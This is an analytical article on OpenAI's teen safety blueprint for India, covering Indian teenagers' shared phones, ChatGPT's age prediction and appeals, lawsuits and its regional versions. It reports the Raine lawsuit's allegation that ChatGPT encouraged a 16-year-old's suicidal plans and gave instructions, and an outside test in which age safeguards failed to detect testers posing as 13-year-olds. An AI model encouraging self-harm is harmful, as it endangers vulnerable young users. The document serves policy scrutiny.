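# OpenAI's Teen Safety Blueprint for India

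## Indian teenagers, ChatGPT and the background to the document

The Teen Safety Blueprint for India is a policy paper by OpenAI, the US company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI published it on 11 February 2026, five days before the India AI Impact Summit opened in New Delhi. In the paper, which has no legal force, OpenAI describes how ChatGPT should treat users under 18 and asks other AI companies to treat them the same way.

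ChatGPT converses in ordinary language, typed or spoken. Its replies come from a language model, software that builds text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. ChatGPT can explain a chemistry problem, draft a letter, write computer code or talk about a bad day at school. It runs in a browser or a phone app, and most people use it for free. The minimum age is 13, according to OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025), so the Blueprint concerns users aged 13 to 17.

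### ChatGPT's users in India

OpenAI has released two sets of figures on the age of its Indian users. Both show a young audience, but neither includes a count of teenagers.

At an event in New Delhi in August 2025, OpenAI said that nearly half of ChatGPT's users in India were under 24. Leah Belsky, who runs the company's education business, added that India had more students on ChatGPT than any other country. The headline of Storyboard18's report, *Half of ChatGPT users in India are students under 24, says OpenAI* (2025), overstates the figure, since not everyone under 24 is a student. The under-24 group also includes both 14-year-old schoolchildren and 23-year-olds in their first jobs.

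The second set, from OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* (2026), appeared in the same month as the Blueprint and counts messages instead of people. Users aged 18 to 24 sent just under half of all messages in India, against about a third worldwide. Users aged 18 to 34 sent about 80%. These shares cover only consumer accounts and rely entirely on the ages users declare. The youngest band in the charts starts at 18, so the charts leave out 15-year-olds who gave their real age and count those who claimed to be 19 as young adults. Because heavy users send more messages, the two sets of figures cannot be combined to estimate how many Indians under 18 use ChatGPT.

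Central Square Foundation's *Bharat Survey for EdTech 2025* (2026) gives a rough idea of how many Indian teenagers use generative AI to learn. The foundation is an Indian education non-profit, and Google's charitable arm supported the survey. Interviewers visited 12,500 households in ten states and asked about one child aged 6 to 18 in each. Children of 14 and over answered for themselves. In grades 9 to 12, roughly ages 14 to 18, 79% of children used technology to learn, and 42% of those, or about one in three of all pupils in these grades, used generative AI for it. The sample leaves out children at the most expensive private schools, who may well use AI more.

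In the state of Maharashtra, 11% of children who learn with technology use ChatGPT and 17% use the Meta AI assistant in WhatsApp, according to Central Square Foundation's *Bharat Survey for EdTech 2025 Maharashtra Factsheet*. Most of the use that children and parents reported was for schoolwork. About 40% of the children who use AI keep using it because it feels like chatting with a person, which may set it apart from a textbook or a video. A grade 10 student in Kerala said they were afraid to bring doubts to teachers, whereas AI "feels like a friend". Of the children who had heard of generative AI, 72% thought it was an internet search application.

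### How Indian teenagers get online

Most Indian families use a phone to go online. *The Evolving Landscape of Digital Inclusion in India* (Ganguly, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is based on a national survey of 47,473 households from 2022 to 2024. Of these households, 95.1% owned a mobile phone, about three-quarters had a smartphone and only 8% had a computer. The poorest fifth of households averaged 1.5 phones and the richest fifth 2.9. Among children aged 13 to 16, 37.8% actively used the internet.

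That last number looks low beside the Annual Status of Education Report (ASER) 2024, a survey that reached 649,491 children in 605 rural districts. Almost 90% of rural 14- to 16-year-olds had a smartphone at home, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Leap in Rural School Enrollment* (2025), an Indian government summary of the results. Some 82% knew how to use one, and three-quarters of those had used it for social media in the preceding week, so well over half of rural teenagers were online, even though rural areas are less connected than the rest of the country. The two surveys asked different questions of slightly different age groups. Part of the fieldwork behind the lower figure is also two years older, and phone use in India has grown very fast. The ASER figure is probably the better guide to teenagers in 2026.

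Most rural teenagers who can use a smartphone use someone else's. In this group, 27% of 14-year-olds and 37.8% of 16-year-olds told ASER's interviewers that they owned one. ThePrint, an Indian news site, reported that ownership was higher among boys (36.2%) than girls (26.9%).

The figure that 62% of Indian teenagers use a shared device comes from a smaller study, the Ideal Internet Report 2024–25 by the RATI Foundation, a Mumbai charity that runs a helpline for victims of online abuse. RATI surveyed 1,277 teenagers in three kinds of place, which BOOM's *The Internet Isn't Built For India's Teens* lists as affluent urban, low-income urban and low-income rural. Open Magazine's *Social Media Addiction* describes a RATI survey of the same number of teenagers, aged 13 to 17, in several cities and rural areas. Among those who used shared phones, 62% had to ask permission every time they wanted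 to go online, or about 38% of the whole sample. Among low-income rural girls who shared a phone, 73% had to ask.

Neither account gives the wording of RATI's question, which could have affected the answers. A girl who owns a phone but lends it to her brother every evening might or might not call it shared. Central Square Foundation counted a phone as shared if anyone else in the household also used the phone that the child used most. By that definition, 68% of all children in its survey had shared access, 4% had a phone to themselves, and the rest had no access. Its sample includes six-year-olds, which lowers the share with their own phone. But the definition must also explain some of the gap with ASER, where around a third of smartphone users aged 14 to 16 said they had their own phone, because a child can own a phone that others also use.

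The 62% figure comes from 1,277 teenagers in three chosen settings, so it is not a national rate. The larger surveys also found that sharing is common, with rates that are if anything higher. Among children with shared access in Central Square Foundation's survey, 75% shared a phone with their mother, 57% with their father and 19% with a sibling or cousin.

Only half of the teenagers RATI surveyed had their own email address, and in the low-income rural group 28% did. Just 18% said they had never shared a password. According to Open Magazine, 84% had a social media account, but nearly half of these teenagers had accounts on borrowed devices. These figures matter because OpenAI wants to treat teenagers differently from adults. Its planned parental controls, for example, start with an email invitation that links a parent's account to a teenager's. This assumes that the parent and teenager have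 separate accounts and, usually, separate phones.

### Asking, estimating and verifying age

To apply rules for teenagers, a company has to know which users are teenagers. Age assurance is the general term for finding out how old a user is. A company can ask for a date of birth and accept the answer, estimate age from evidence such as account details and behaviour, or verify it by checking an identity document or a selfie. OpenAI uses the term "age prediction" for estimation by its own software.

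Apar Gupta of the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, told the German broadcaster DW in a discussion of social media bans that children will get round the rule if they declare their own age, and that ID checks raise concerns about privacy and surveillance. Estimating age avoids asking everyone for a document, but it mistakes some adults for minors and some minors for adults. OpenAI acknowledged in September 2025 that even the most advanced systems would sometimes struggle to predict age. It chose to give users whose age was in doubt the restricted under-18 experience and let adults prove their age to leave it.

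All of these methods are less reliable on a shared phone because they attach an age to an account. A mother can pass an ID check and later hand the phone to her son.

### The Raine lawsuit and the pressure on OpenAI

OpenAI developed its separate approach to teenagers after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County, California, died by suicide in 2025. On 26 August that year, his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court. They allege that ChatGPT validated and encouraged their son's suicidal plans and gave him detailed instructions in his final hours, according to *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a press release from Tech Justice Law Project, one of the organisations representing them.

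The family's lawsuit treats ChatGPT as a defective product. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) claims strict product liability and negligence, both for faulty design and failure to warn, as well as wrongful death and a violation of California's unfair competition law. Strict liability is harder on a company than negligence because a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. As part of the design claims, the family alleges that OpenAI already had technology to block users seeking copyrighted material but decided not to use it in conversations about self-harm. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported this allegation and said that OpenAI published a blog post on the day of the filing about safeguards it hoped to improve, including content blocking and access to emergency services.

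Three weeks later OpenAI announced that it would predict users' ages and give parents controls. It said that it puts teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom when these conflict, and that ChatGPT should not answer a 15-year-old the way it answers an adult. OpenAI credited talks with experts, advocacy groups and policymakers and did not mention the Raines. Given the timing, their lawsuit probably played a part.

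In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered OpenAI and six other companies to explain how they test and monitor the effects of their chatbots on children and teenagers. The attorneys general of eight states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) announced lawsuits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after the Blueprint appeared. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that the states filed separately but used the same lawyers, and that their filings share long identical passages. They also note that many of the accusations resemble those that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had settled in August.

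On 30 January 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy ordered that a group of California lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health be coordinated, so that one court can handle the evidence and legal questions they share. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) gives the number of cases as 13 and names the Raine case among them, while MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) gives it as 12. Murphy put the cases on hold until a trial judge took over. By late July there were about two dozen suits over self-harm and suicide, and the plaintiffs' lawyers told the court to expect 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). The judge was then only beginning to plan the litigation, which could last for years, and the Raines' account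 of what ChatGPT did remains an allegation.

OpenAI has argued against raising its minimum age to 18, most fully in *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026), which likens doing so to telling an earlier generation to stay off the internet until adulthood. The company adds that in a given week nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity. However, "information" can cover almost any question, and a teenager who asks for help with algebra may also want to talk about something quite different. The statistic supports the claim that teenagers find ChatGPT useful, but it has little bearing on how often they turn to it in distress, which is the use at issue in the Raine case.

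### OpenAI's steps before the Blueprint

- **16 September 2025:** OpenAI announces plans for age prediction and parental controls.
- **Late September 2025:** OpenAI launches parental controls.
- **November 2025:** OpenAI publishes an earlier teen safety blueprint, not specific to India.
- **December 2025:** OpenAI adds principles for users under 18 to its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave.
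- **January 2026:** OpenAI begins to roll out age prediction in ChatGPT.

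## What the Teen Safety Blueprint for India says

In the Blueprint, OpenAI describes ChatGPT's existing safeguards, promises improvements and recommends industry-wide rules. The quotations from the Blueprint below come from press coverage. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Prioritise Safety Over Privacy For Minors In New India-Specific Blueprint* (2026), a report by the news agency Press Trust of India (PTI), quotes it at greatest length. Creative Brands' *OPENAI UNVEILS TEEN SAFETY BLUEPRINT FOR INDIA* (2026), a trade magazine article, goes through it point by point. Infinity Compliance's *OpenAI details safeguards for teens in India* reproduces a Hindustan Times article that places the Blueprint alongside OpenAI's earlier papers.

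Much of the text is not specific to India. The passage on age estimation that PTI quoted appears almost word for word in OpenAI's *Protecting Teen ChatGPT Users* (2026), the version for Japan, published a month later. The passage is under the heading "Global Policy", before a part written for Japanese readers. The global part probably comes from OpenAI's first teen safety blueprint, published in November 2025, and shows roughly what the standard text was before the company added material on India.

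### Access to AI as a right

OpenAI starts from the idea that the first generation to grow up with AI has a right to safe and trustworthy AI. PTI reported this as a "fundamental right". In India, that term refers to rights listed in the constitution that people can enforce in court, and chatbot use is not one of them. OpenAI wrote only "a right" in the Japanese version and in *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots* (2026), so PTI may have added the word "fundamental".

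In both of those versions, OpenAI's reason is that AI can help people unlock their potential and shape their futures. This shows that access is valuable, but not that anyone has a right to it, just as the value of private tuition doesn't show that anyone has a right to tuition. OpenAI also doesn't say who would have to provide access for a teenager whose family has one phone.

The idea that teenagers have a right to AI is useful for arguing against bans. If they have that right, a ban wrongs them, and the only question left is which safeguards they need. OpenAI has a commercial interest in that conclusion, since India is one of its largest and fastest-growing markets. When OpenAI released the November 2025 blueprint, US senators were proposing to ban chatbots for minors. Axios' *OpenAI unveils blueprint for teen AI safety standards* (2025) described the blueprint as an attempt to get ahead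 of criticism and shape the norms for teenagers' use of AI.

Indian politicians were also considering restrictions, though on social media. Karnataka and Andhra Pradesh announced theirs on 6 March 2026, less than a month after the Blueprint, according to Enakshi Ganguly of *Outlook Business*. OpenAI wants lawmakers to treat chatbots differently. In the European version, it says social media is designed to capture attention, while AI is a tool for building, discovery, education and creativity. Much of what teenagers do with ChatGPT fits that description, but many of the children surveyed in Maharashtra kept using AI because it feels like chatting with a person, so the contrast is less sharp than OpenAI suggests.

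### Safety before privacy and freedom

For users under 18, OpenAI ranks safety above privacy and freedom. This ranking comes from *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, an essay its chief executive published five months before the blueprint (Altman, 2025). The essay begins with the case for privacy. Altman argues that people tell chatbots the kind of thing they would tell a doctor or a lawyer, so conversations with AI should have the same special legal protection. He allows for exceptions. Automated systems would look for serious misuse, and a threat to someone's life might go to a human reviewer.

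Altman then argued that adults should be free to use ChatGPT as they like within broad limits. He said it should flirt with adults who ask and help them write a short story in which a character dies by suicide, but should do neither for teenagers. If a user under 18 has suicidal thoughts, OpenAI will try to contact the parents and, if it cannot reach them and harm is imminent, the authorities. Altman acknowledged that the three principles conflict and that not everyone would agree with how OpenAI resolved the conflict.

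The blueprint affects privacy mainly through age prediction, which draws on how a person uses ChatGPT, and through messages to parents. Most of its rules for teenagers do not affect privacy. For example, if ChatGPT refuses to rate a girl's looks, she loses a little freedom, but nobody learns anything about her.

The case for putting safety first there is that the harms can be very unequal. A mistaken message to a parent embarrasses a teenager and may cause a bad evening at home, while a missed warning can end in a death. A parent can also do things a chatbot cannot, such as sit with a child through the night or take them to a doctor. Altman's reasons were that the technology is new and powerful and that minors need significant protection.

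However, Altman's argument for privacy applies to teenagers too. Teenage patients, like adults, speak frankly because they expect the doctor to keep what they say private. A teenager who thinks a parent will hear about a conversation may never start it, or may take it to a chatbot with no safeguards. For some teenagers the trouble is at home, and a message to a parent may make it worse.

There is some evidence that Indian girls in particular keep quiet about harm. BOOM reports that in the RATI Foundation's survey of teenagers, girls felt more distress at violent images and hate speech but took less formal action, and speaking up often seemed worse for them than the harm itself. A girl who has to ask for the phone every time could lose access to it if she speaks up.

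In *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers*, Vaishnavi J (2025) objected to the idea of a trade-off. Vaishnavi J, who advises companies on young users and used to head youth policy at Meta, praises OpenAI for its candour but argues that talk of an inevitable conflict draws attention away from methods that serve both aims. For example, a user can provide a cryptographic proof that they are over 18 without revealing who they are. A phone can also estimate its user's age itself, so the underlying data need not leave the device.

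Vaishnavi J does not think such methods fully remove the conflict. Age prediction relies on behavioural signals, which brings it close to surveillance, but a company that collects fewer signals may mistake more 13-year-olds for adults. The essay also warns that a flat refusal can leave a lonely teenager feeling dismissed, who may then look for comfort in riskier parts of the internet. A safety rule could therefore make teenagers less safe, depending on how ChatGPT words the refusal.

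In June 2026, OpenAI told Indian parents that its controls do not give them routine access to a teenager's private conversations, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI launches Open Dialogues initiative to address AI youth safety in India*. The alerts it sends parents about self-harm leave out the teenager's exact words, according to the security company Bitdefender. When OpenAI extended alerts in July 2026 to cases where it had closed a teenager's account over violent threats, it again said that this approach respected teenagers' privacy.

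This is a fair reply to the fear that parents will read everything. It also brings the rule for teenagers closer to the rule for adults than the slogan suggests, because Altman accepts that a threat to life can override an adult's privacy too. The main difference is that a teenager's parents may find out. But this only works if the teenager has a separate account. If they borrow a phone and use their mother's account, she can scroll up and read the conversation.

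### Existing safeguards, promises and recommendations

OpenAI lists several protections that ChatGPT already gave all users in February 2026. ChatGPT reminds people to take a break during long sessions and directs those who express suicidal intent to real-world help. OpenAI also tries to stop anyone from using its systems to make child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and reports confirmed cases to the authorities. OpenAI calls this work "industry-leading". A separate paper, OpenAI's *Introducing the Child Safety Blueprint* (2026), covers child sexual exploitation and US law.

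Parental controls are also an existing protection, available since late September 2025. OpenAI had begun to roll out age prediction before the Blueprint appeared, too. But PTI reported that OpenAI "is introducing" parental controls, and Business Today reported much the same. An Indian parent who read the news on 11 February could easily have thought that parental controls and age prediction were both new.

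The blueprint contains fewer promises. The clearest is that OpenAI "will default to protective safeguards" when it lacks the information to predict someone's age. OpenAI also intends to make the route to real-world help more prominent for teenagers than for adults. It promises to keep consulting Indian parents, teachers, researchers and child safety experts, to listen to teenagers, and to support independent research on how AI affects their well-being.

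OpenAI had already held some of these consultations. TelecomLive's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI launches Teen Safety Blueprint for India* quotes the company as saying that conversations with policymakers, regulators, educators, child safety experts and mental health practitioners informed its plans. The list does not include teenagers or parents, and the press accounts do not name any Indian organisation that took part.

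Most of the detailed rules are recommendations to the whole industry. OpenAI writes that "AI companies should identify teens on their platforms", preferably with tools that collect little sensitive data. Where possible, companies might also rely on the phone's operating system or the app store to determine a user's age. They should then apply safety policies with these rules for users under 18:

- The system should not depict suicide or self-harm.
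- It should not produce graphic or immersive sexual or violent content, including role-play.
- It should not encourage dangerous stunts, explain how to do them or help teenagers obtain illegal substances.
- It should not reinforce harmful body ideals by rating looks, comparing bodies or coaching restrictive diets.

The blueprint recommends parental controls that ChatGPT already has. They let a parent link accounts by email, manage how the AI responds, turn off memory and chat history, set blackout hours and receive an alert if the teenager's activity suggests an intent to self-harm. OpenAI also recommends advisory councils of outside experts in mental health and child development. It set up its own council on well-being in October 2025.

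The blueprint contains both promises and recommendations. Phrases like "We will default" commit OpenAI to something, while "AI companies should" commits nobody, even if OpenAI already follows its own advice. The difference is easy to miss in news reports, which present nearly everything as a plan. OpenAI asks policymakers for little that is specific. It wants schools to teach AI literacy alongside traditional subjects, calls for regulators and standard-setting bodies to coordinate, and offers to help shape public policy.

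### What OpenAI added for India

OpenAI wrote the first blueprint mainly for policymakers. *Introducing the Teen Safety Blueprint* (2025) calls it a practical starting point for setting standards for teenagers' use of AI, and says the company is not waiting for regulation before it acts. The Indian blueprint repeats that note's main themes of age-appropriate design, product safeguards and continuing research. OpenAI was still "building toward" age prediction in November but was using it by February.

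The largest addition is about how Indian teenagers get online. OpenAI cites the RATI Foundation's figure that 62% share devices, and says most safety tools assume an English-speaking user with a private device. Indian teenagers often live in homes where several languages are spoken, and parents, siblings and teachers are closely involved in what they do online. OpenAI concludes that protections should be built in and on by default, so that they do not depend on a parent finding the right setting.

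The blueprint describes Indian conditions well, and protection by default makes sense for families who will never open a settings menu. But default protection does not solve the problem of shared phones, since a 14-year-old using an adult's account may well get the adult default. OpenAI also offers India its standard product despite the conditions it describes. Its parental controls, for example, begin with the same email invitation as in the Japanese and European versions, although many Indian teenagers have no email address.

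The press accounts mention no commitment on how well the safeguards should work in Hindi, Tamil or Bengali, or in the mixture of Hindi and English that many teenagers type. OpenAI does publish some material in Indian languages, including *मजबूत टीन सेफ्टी प्रोटेक्शंस* ("Strong teen safety protections"), a Hindi sheet that compares the settings for adults and teenagers. The sheet carries the note "Localization 02.09", which probably means 9 February, two days before the Blueprint came out.

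According to the sheet, adults and teenagers get different experiences by default, and teenagers get extra protection from harmful topics and encouragement to seek help offline. Adults on the free tier or the Go subscription may see advertisements, while teenagers currently see none on any plan. In Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, safe search is on by default for teenagers and hides explicit links. In Sora, its video app, adults cannot start direct messages with teenagers. Sora also filters more content for teenagers, does not recommend their accounts to adults and turns endless scrolling off for them by default.

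A parent would learn more from this sheet than from most of the Blueprint, but the sheet leaves out what happens when OpenAI is unsure of someone's age. Much of its vocabulary is English written in Hindi script, including "safeguards", "default" and "infinite scroll", so a parent who reads Hindi but knows little English may struggle with it.

The Hindi sheet is also out of date. It says that teenagers cannot yet connect their electronic health records to ChatGPT. The English version, OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, now says that eligible teenagers in the United States can. The health feature is on by default, and a parent with a linked account can turn it off. The feature is not available in India, so the change does not affect families there, but it shows that the translation is not always updated when the original changes.

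OpenAI had already addressed AI literacy in *A Strong and Safe Start with AI* (2025), a separate paper on teaching teenagers about AI, published in the same month as the first blueprint. The India blueprint combines literacy and safety in one document and aims for teenagers to understand where AI can fail as well as how to use it. This suits India, where, at least in Maharashtra, most children who had heard of generative AI thought it was an internet search application.

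OpenAI aligns the Blueprint in general terms with India's wider discussions on AI, but the press accounts mention no Indian statute. One would expect a reference to the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, which treats everyone under 18 as a child.

### The Japanese and European versions

OpenAI published the Japanese version in March 2026 and the European version in May. The table compares them with press reports of the Indian one.

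| | India (February 2026) | Japan (March 2026) | Europe (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main readers | Families, teachers, AI companies and policymakers | Much the same | Lawmakers in the EU and UK |
| Safety and privacy | Safety above privacy and freedom | Safety above privacy and freedom | No ranking |
| Local circumstances | Shared devices, many languages, involved families and teachers | Wide use of generative AI by high school students | Existing regulation and partnerships with schools |
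| Appeal against an age estimate | Not reported | Yes | Yes |
| Suicide and self-harm | AI should not depict them | AI should not depict them | AI should not encourage them |
| Secrets from trusted adults | Not reported | AI should not teach minors to hide unsafe behaviour | AI should not encourage secrets |
| Notice to parents when a teenager changes a safety setting | Not reported | No | Yes |
| Law | General reference to AI governance | General statement that OpenAI complies | Names several laws, including the EU's GDPR and AI Act |

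Only the Indian version addresses shared devices and the assumption that users speak English. Most of the other differences are additions in later versions, though some of these may have been in the Indian text but not in the press coverage. The Indian text may have lacked the Japanese version's sentence giving users a way to appeal. That sentence comes just before the promise to default to protective safeguards, and PTI quoted the same passage from the Indian version without it or any sign of a cut. Adults could already prove their age in practice, so the omission probably made little difference to them.

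The rule about secrets may not have changed much either. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) already included an instruction for ChatGPT to take extra care when a teenager asks it to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour. The Model Spec applies in India as elsewhere.

The change from "depict" to "encourage" in the European version could matter more. Read strictly, the Indian wording would prevent ChatGPT from retelling the end of *Romeo and Juliet* to a 16-year-old studying the play, while the European wording would allow it.

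The ranking of safety above privacy is also missing from OpenAI's proposals for Europe. For Japan, OpenAI (2026) went further than in India and said that safety may override convenience as well as privacy. For Europe, it referred instead to proportionality, fundamental rights and collecting as little data as possible, and it wanted parents told about changed settings only where this fits the child's age and rights. These terms come from European privacy law, so OpenAI probably chose them to suit European readers. The product seems to have changed less than the language, since OpenAI still asked European lawmakers to require alerts to parents by default when a teenager with a linked account expresses suicidal intent.

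OpenAI asked European lawmakers for many other duties. It wants laws that ban manipulative design aimed at minors, make chatbots disclose that they are not human and require companies to publish child safety policies. In India, it offered to work with policymakers on rules it did not specify. The European Union already had extensive digital regulation, which gave OpenAI a reason to be specific about further rules. Even so, an Indian official looking for possible legal duties would find the European paper more useful than the Indian one.

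### No targets, deadlines or outside audit

Press accounts of the Blueprint mention no target, deadline, acceptable error rate or outside audit, and the Japanese version contains none. OpenAI describes the Indian document as a framework that will evolve, and it can revise the document at any time.

This makes it hard to say what would count as failure. If age prediction treated one in ten Indian 15-year-olds as adults, we couldn't tell from the reported text whether OpenAI would consider that a success, or when it would have to do better. Vaishnavi J had asked what level of accuracy is good enough when the system can mistake a 13-year-old for an adult, and her question was still unanswered when the Blueprint appeared. The Hindustan Times also asked whether cultural and regional differences would cause errors in age estimation. OpenAI could answer with separate error rates for India, ideally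 by language and by whether the teenager shares a phone.

Torney and Radesky asked for similar figures later in 2026, when OpenAI released a set of features called ChatGPT for Teens. They wrote *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* for Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that reviews technology for families and has worked with OpenAI. They asked how well the company detects teenagers who are logged out or gave a false age, how many families have linked their accounts, how long alerts take to reach parents, and how often the system fails to send one. OpenAI is well placed to measure most of these things, and a blueprint could have committed it to publishing the figures.

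The later papers partly address this. The European version recommends that companies test their under-18 policies before release and monitor them afterwards, but it does not call for external testing. OpenAI's *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership*, published in June 2026, proposes an international institute to strengthen safeguards and standards for young people. With ChatGPT for Teens, OpenAI promised to include tests of how its models treat users under 18 in its system cards, the documents it publishes about each new model. Torney and Radesky welcomed that promise but still wanted external testing.

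## How ChatGPT estimates whether a user is under 18

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on 20 January 2026, three weeks before it published the Blueprint. NDTV's *OpenAI Brings Age Prediction On ChatGPT To Reduce Exposure To Adult Content* described the rollout as global. OpenAI set a later date only for the European Union, so age prediction probably covered Indian accounts from the start.

### From signals to settings

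ChatGPT asks for the user's age at sign-up. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), users who give an age from 13 to 17 go straight into the under-18 experience, which OpenAI expanded in August 2026 and now calls ChatGPT for Teens. If a user claims to be an adult, the model can still classify them as under 18.

OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists some of the signals used in the estimate, including how long the account has existed, the times of day when someone is active, usage patterns over time and the user's stated age. A later help page, OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics of conversation. The model has to combine many signals because none of these proves much alone. For example, an account that is inactive during school hours and used for algebra in the evening probably belongs to a pupil, but it could belong to a maths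 tutor. Neither document gives the signals' weights or the probability at which an account counts as a minor's.

The estimate can change as the account builds up a history, so a user who has had adult settings for a year may lose them. ChatGPT then applies the teen protections, emails the user and shows a prompt to verify their age. The account stays active. Users can see their age category in the account settings but cannot edit it.

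If ChatGPT estimates that the holder of a teen account is 18 or older, it gives about a week's notice and then removes the teen protections and any link to a parent's account, according to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*, which describes these automatic changes as still rolling out. The parent also gets a notice but cannot correct a mistake, because only the teenager can verify the age on the account, and a 16-year-old who prefers the adult settings has little reason to do so.

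### When OpenAI is unsure

OpenAI responds to most concerns about accuracy by promising to treat users as under 18 when their age is in doubt. In the January announcement, it described this more vaguely as defaulting to "a safer experience".

OpenAI does not seem to apply this rule literally. Doing so would put every new account into the under-18 experience, since a new account has no history to analyse. When outside testers registered accounts as 19-year-olds, ChatGPT gave them adult settings without asking for proof. A stated adult age is apparently enough to remove the doubt, at least until the model detects evidence against it.

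People can also use ChatGPT without logging in, so the age-prediction model has no stated age or account history to use. Under OpenAI's own rule, these users should get the protective settings, but its descriptions of age prediction cover only accounts. Torney and Radesky ask how well the company detects logged-out teenagers, but it is also unclear whether it tries to detect them.

### Proving one's age

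An adult whom the model mistakes for a teenager can appeal through Persona, an identity-verification company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a photo of a government ID, or both. If the user provides both, Persona checks that the faces match. A selfie alone gives only another estimate of the user's age, so a young-looking 19-year-old may still need an ID.

OpenAI does not list the documents that Persona accepts in India. It says they vary by country and users will see the options during verification. Its general examples include passports, driving licences and national ID cards, and the document must show a full name, date of birth and clear photo. An Aadhaar card, the identity card that most Indians have, would seem to qualify, though OpenAI does not confirm this. Users may cover the ID number before uploading the photo, which would matter to Indians who use their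 Aadhaar number for banking and welfare payments.

It is also unclear whether every Indian adult can appeal. In January OpenAI promised that users wrongly placed in the under-18 experience would "always have a fast, simple way" to confirm their age. By November the help page said that availability varied by account, and that some phones displayed the option to people who could not use it. Adults who lost their adult settings after a new prediction can verify at any time, but others have to check whether their account is eligible. In Italy, by contrast, verification is a legal requirement, according to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?*

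Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age estimate, but not the image. This reduces the loss of privacy but doesn't eliminate it, and Altman conceded in 2025 that asking for ID in some countries would be a privacy compromise for adults.

Once a user has verified their age, OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account. This is sensible when an adult is the only user, but it works badly for families who share an account, because age prediction no longer runs when a teenager uses it.

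### Adult content and the reported 12% error rate

OpenAI built age prediction both to protect teenagers and to relax the rules for adults. In October 2025, a month after OpenAI announced the system, Altman said that ChatGPT would produce erotica for verified adults from December. The investor Mark Cuban replied that the plan could "backfire hard" because parents would not trust the age filters (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI responded by pointing to the age prediction system it was building.

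OpenAI's advisory council on well-being unanimously opposed the planned erotic mode in January 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. Council members expected minors to find ways around the protections. In early March OpenAI postponed the feature indefinitely, citing other priorities, internal concerns and technical problems, but said it would still release it.

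The same report gives the only known error rate for age prediction. At times, the system classified about 12% of minors as adults. The Decoder adds that ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week. If the rate held for all of them, about 12 million minors a week would have had adult settings.

That total is only a rough guide. Keegan, in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*, repeats the 12% but omits the words "at times", which matter because the rate may have been higher or lower in other months. Neither account describes the sample or gives a figure for India. It is also unclear whether the 12% includes teenagers who gave their real age at sign-up. They are easy to classify, so if OpenAI counted them, the model must have missed a larger share of those who lied.

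There is no comparable figure for adults whom the model mistakes for minors, only complaints. PiunikaWeb (2025) described a thread with hundreds of upvotes, started by a user whom ChatGPT had flagged as a minor. A paying subscriber asked why a credit card did not count as proof of adulthood. This was in November, two months before the official rollout, so OpenAI must already have been testing the system. After the rollout, TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported more adults stuck with teen settings, some of whom thought the process for removing them invaded their privacy. These complaints show that the error happens but not how often, since people whom ChatGPT classifies correctly have no reason to post about it.

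OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing both rates. It had not done so by August 2026, according to Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, quoted in Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*. Before the system was released, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025) called for external audits of it.

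### An outside test

Common Sense Media's research arm tried to trigger ChatGPT's age-estimation system in September 2026, as reported in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and then wrote as young adolescents. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, on subjects such as puberty, locker combinations, summer camps and needing a parent's permission. Eventually they said they were 13 and in middle school.

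ChatGPT never moved the accounts to the under-18 experience, although its replies took the stated age into account. One reply began, "At 13, people can also be at wildly different stages of growing" (Fowler, 2026, *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*). So the language model that wrote the replies used the stated age, but the separate system that chooses the settings either did not receive it or gave it too little weight. A parent who saw this reply might reasonably conclude that the teen protections were on.

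This result is much worse than a 12% miss rate would suggest. If the model missed 12% of minors at random, the chance of it missing even three in a row would be less than 1 in 500. However, the test accounts were not typical, partly because they had very little history, which is one of the main signals. Adults wrote the prompts, about 140 a day, partly during school hours when many pupils would be offline. All the accounts were in the San Francisco Bay Area. The test therefore cannot give a miss rate for ordinary teenagers, especially Indian ones.

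It is still good evidence that the promise to be cautious does not work as a parent would expect. A user who repeatedly gives their age as 13 at least creates doubt, even though people sometimes type "I am 13" for other reasons, such as writing a story or asking a question for a child. OpenAI's stated policy is to resolve doubt in favour of protection. Fowler, who works with the institute, argues that OpenAI should either identify teenagers much faster or check ages more strictly before giving anyone access.

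### A worked example

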